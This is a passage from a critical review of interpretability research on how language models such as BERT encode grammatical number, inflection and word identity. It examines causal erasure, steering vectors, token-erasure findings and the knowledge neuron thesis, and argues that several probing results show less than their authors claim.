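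Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only a probe does. They first checked that linear probes could read grammatical number from BERT's representations, and found that the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of both nouns and verbs at every layer. They then erased number from one layer at a time, using Elazar and colleagues' method, and measured the effect on later layers and on BERT's choice of verb.

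BERT got worse at subject-verb agreement as it lost information about number. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the alignment between the two as "precise" and as strong evidence that BERT relies on the erased encodings. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT uses a linear encoding of number for this task. They also found that the information passes from the noun to the verb's position between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

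They also found that BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and for verbs. Yet a single linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number almost perfectly, so it seemed to have merged the two encodings into one category. High selectivity wouldn't reveal this merging, because the control task doesn't test for it.

### Can removal damage other information?

The main objection to these experiments is that removing one property may damage others. Grammatical features often occur together, and a probe trained to predict one may partly rely on another. If removing the subject's number also removes some information about a nearby noun's number, either loss could explain a change in the verb BERT predicts.

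Elazar and colleagues tested whether removing a property also destroyed other information by giving the property back as an extra input and retraining the prediction layer. On ordinary text, accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing those labels had evidently destroyed other information. Even a full recovery is hard to interpret, because the retraining and extra input raised accuracy by three to four points when nothing had been removed.

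Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This is a different meaning of "selective" from Hewitt and Liang's.) Their overall score for reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$, each between 0 and 1:

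$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0.

The researchers tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was the grammatical number of *boy*, and the property to leave alone was the grammatical number of *keys*. Two methods erased the target property, and the other four switched it, for example from singular to plural. To judge the results, they trained separate probes on different sentences, chosen so that the two numbers were statistically independent.

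Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. The two methods that erased the property were far less reliable than the four that changed it. Elazar and colleagues and Lasri and colleagues used one of the two erasure methods. Their experiments are still much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, but the size of the drop in performance after erasure does not reliably measure how much BERT depends on a property.

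Canby and colleagues used probes to judge completeness and selectivity, so their scores have some of the uncertainty of probing. But they also measured BERT's behaviour and found that the more reliable interventions had a greater effect on it. They argue that the most serious criticisms apply to erasing a property rather than to changing it.

### What did the steering experiments test?

Li and Subramani also changed properties in this way. Their paper describes inflection as "highly steerable" and presents the experiments as a link from probing to "causal control". To steer from the past tense to the *-ing* form, they average the representations of past-tense words and of *-ing* forms at a given layer and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this difference to the representation of a word such as *jumped*:

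$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{ing}} - \mu_{\text{past}})$$

The intervention succeeds, or "flips" the word, if the linear probe then prefers *-ing*. For most models, it flipped 98% to 100% of the 1,000 test words at every layer.

This test does not depend on the model's response. Li and Subramani acknowledge in their limitations section that the experiments "measure changes in classifier performance rather than downstream model outputs". They say that testing the effect on generated text would require a more complex design.

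The high flip rates are also nearly inevitable. Training pushes the linear probe to output 1 for a word's correct category and 0 for the others. If the probe is accurate, the average past-tense representation scores about 1 for past and 0 for *-ing*, and the average *-ing* representation does the reverse. Subtracting the past-tense average from the *-ing* average therefore gives a vector that scores about +1 for *-ing* and −1 for past. *Jumped* starts with about 1 for past and 0 for *-ing*, so adding this vector once swaps the two scores. Adding it five times gives about −4 for past and 5 for *-ing*.

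Arbitrary categories would pass a similar test. Take two categories $a$ and $b$ with $n$ training words each, and let $d$ be a column of numbers with 1 for every word in $a$, −1 for every word in $b$ and 0 for the rest. With the ridge regression formula that Li and Subramani use for their probe, adding $\alpha(\mu_a - \mu_b)$ raises the score of $a$ relative to that of $b$ by

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\; d^{\top}X\,(X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}d$$

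if the averages come from the probe's training words. This quantity is positive unless the two averages are identical, whatever the labels mean. With a large enough $\alpha$, a researcher could therefore "steer" a word from one random control label to another. The steering results mostly confirm that a linear probe can read inflection, which its accuracy had already shown.

In the appendix, the steering vector is instead the average activation for the target category minus $\lambda$ times the average of the other categories' averages, where $\lambda$ (here the steering strength) is between 1 and 100. At 100, the vector is almost entirely an ordinary activation with its sign reversed and its size multiplied by about a hundred. The altered representation is unlikely to resemble anything the model normally computes, but the probe's prediction would still flip.

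The one clear exception to the high flip rates was DeBERTa-v3-Large, where steering suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way up the layers. The abstract links weaker steering to compression of middle-layer representations into very few dimensions. But Li and Subramani find that kind of compression in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and describe DeBERTa's as gradual, so the explanation doesn't fit DeBERTa.

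To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, a researcher could pass the altered representation through the rest of the model. With BERT, for example, they could hide the verb in "The children ___ home yesterday", steer the representation at the gap from the past tense to the *-ing* form, and compare the probabilities of *walked* and *walking*. If *walking* became more likely but *jumping* did not overtake it, the intervention would have changed the inflection without changing the choice of verb. A useful comparison would be to steer the representation by the same distance between random groups of words.

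### Does falling lexeme accuracy locate word knowledge?

Linear probes identify lexemes less accurately in higher layers, with accuracy falling from 0.858 at the bottom of BERT-Base to 0.507 at the top. The probes read activations, where a word's identity becomes harder to recover as the model mixes in context, so the decline doesn't show that the lower layers store knowledge of words and the higher layers don't.

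The top of the network is a counterexample, because lexeme accuracy can be at its lowest there, right beside a large store of information about individual words. To predict the next word, a language model compares its final representation with a separate vector for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors are weights, and they are as specific to individual tokens as anything in the model. In many models, they are the same vectors as in the embedding table at the bottom.

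Li and Subramani also write that lexical and inflectional information "reside primarily in the residual stream". They base this on a comparison with the outputs of the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 for attention outputs. We would expect roughly this gap, because the residual stream begins with the word's own embedding, while an attention output contains only what one layer adds. Li and Subramani also averaged the outputs of all the heads, which may have discarded information. The residual stream and attention outputs are both activations, so comparing them doesn't show which weights store words.

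One of Li and Subramani's experiments does examine weights. They tested analogies such as *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen* in the embedding table, using either a single vector for each whole word or the average of the vectors for its pieces. Whole-word vectors did much better, and Li and Subramani infer that linguistic regularities are "primarily stored in whole-word embeddings". The result shows that the table contains such regularities for whole words. But a model combines the pieces of a word in the layers after the embedding table, not by averaging their embeddings, and this experiment doesn't test those layers.

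### How subword tokens become words

*From Tokens to Words* (2025), which Li and Subramani cite as a reason for probing a word's last token, reports that language models combine subword tokens into a representation of the whole word. This happens at the word's last token, mainly in the early and middle layers. It happens even if the researchers misspell the word or split it arbitrarily, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*. When Kaplan and colleagues fed the combined vector back into a model in place of an ordinary input embedding, the model could often treat it as the complete word. They conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

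Feucht and colleagues describe a related effect in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means "north" or "east". At the last token of such words, and of names like *Neil Young*, information about the current and preceding tokens quickly becomes harder to decode in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues take this "erasure" as a sign that the model treats the tokens as a single unit.

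A drop in decodable information about tokens can therefore mean that the model has recognised a word. This doesn't directly explain the decline in lexeme accuracy, since a lexeme probe predicts the word and not its pieces. But it is a good reason not to take falling accuracy as evidence that a layer contributes no knowledge of words.

Feeding the assembled vector back into the model gives evidence that the model uses it, because the result depends on how the model responds. The test doesn't show which weights store the knowledge. The pieces of *northeastern* don't reveal its meaning, so the weights must contain information about how the pieces combine, but that information could be spread over several layers.

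### What would show that particular weights store a word?

Researchers have to intervene on a model's weights to support a claim about them, and even a successful intervention can mislead. According to the "knowledge neuron" thesis, a model's MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) work like a memory from which the model retrieves facts. Supporters point out that changing selected MLP weights can change which facts a model states.

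Niu and colleagues challenged the Knowledge Neuron Thesis in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They showed that the methods used to edit facts could also change how a model expresses certain grammatical patterns, and that a more thorough evaluation of edited facts did not support the thesis. They call it an oversimplification at best. In their view, the MLP weights may store complex patterns, but these patterns are not knowledge, and an adequate explanation must also cover attention and how layers work together.

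Suppose a researcher claims that certain weights store *went* as the past tense of *go*. Changing those weights should stop the model from producing *went* in many different sentences, including ones unlike those used to find the weights. The model should still produce *walked* and *took*, and still use *go* with its usual meaning. Equally large changes to other weights should not have the same effect. Even if all these results held, the weights might only help the model retrieve or express *went*, with the information itself stored elsewhere.
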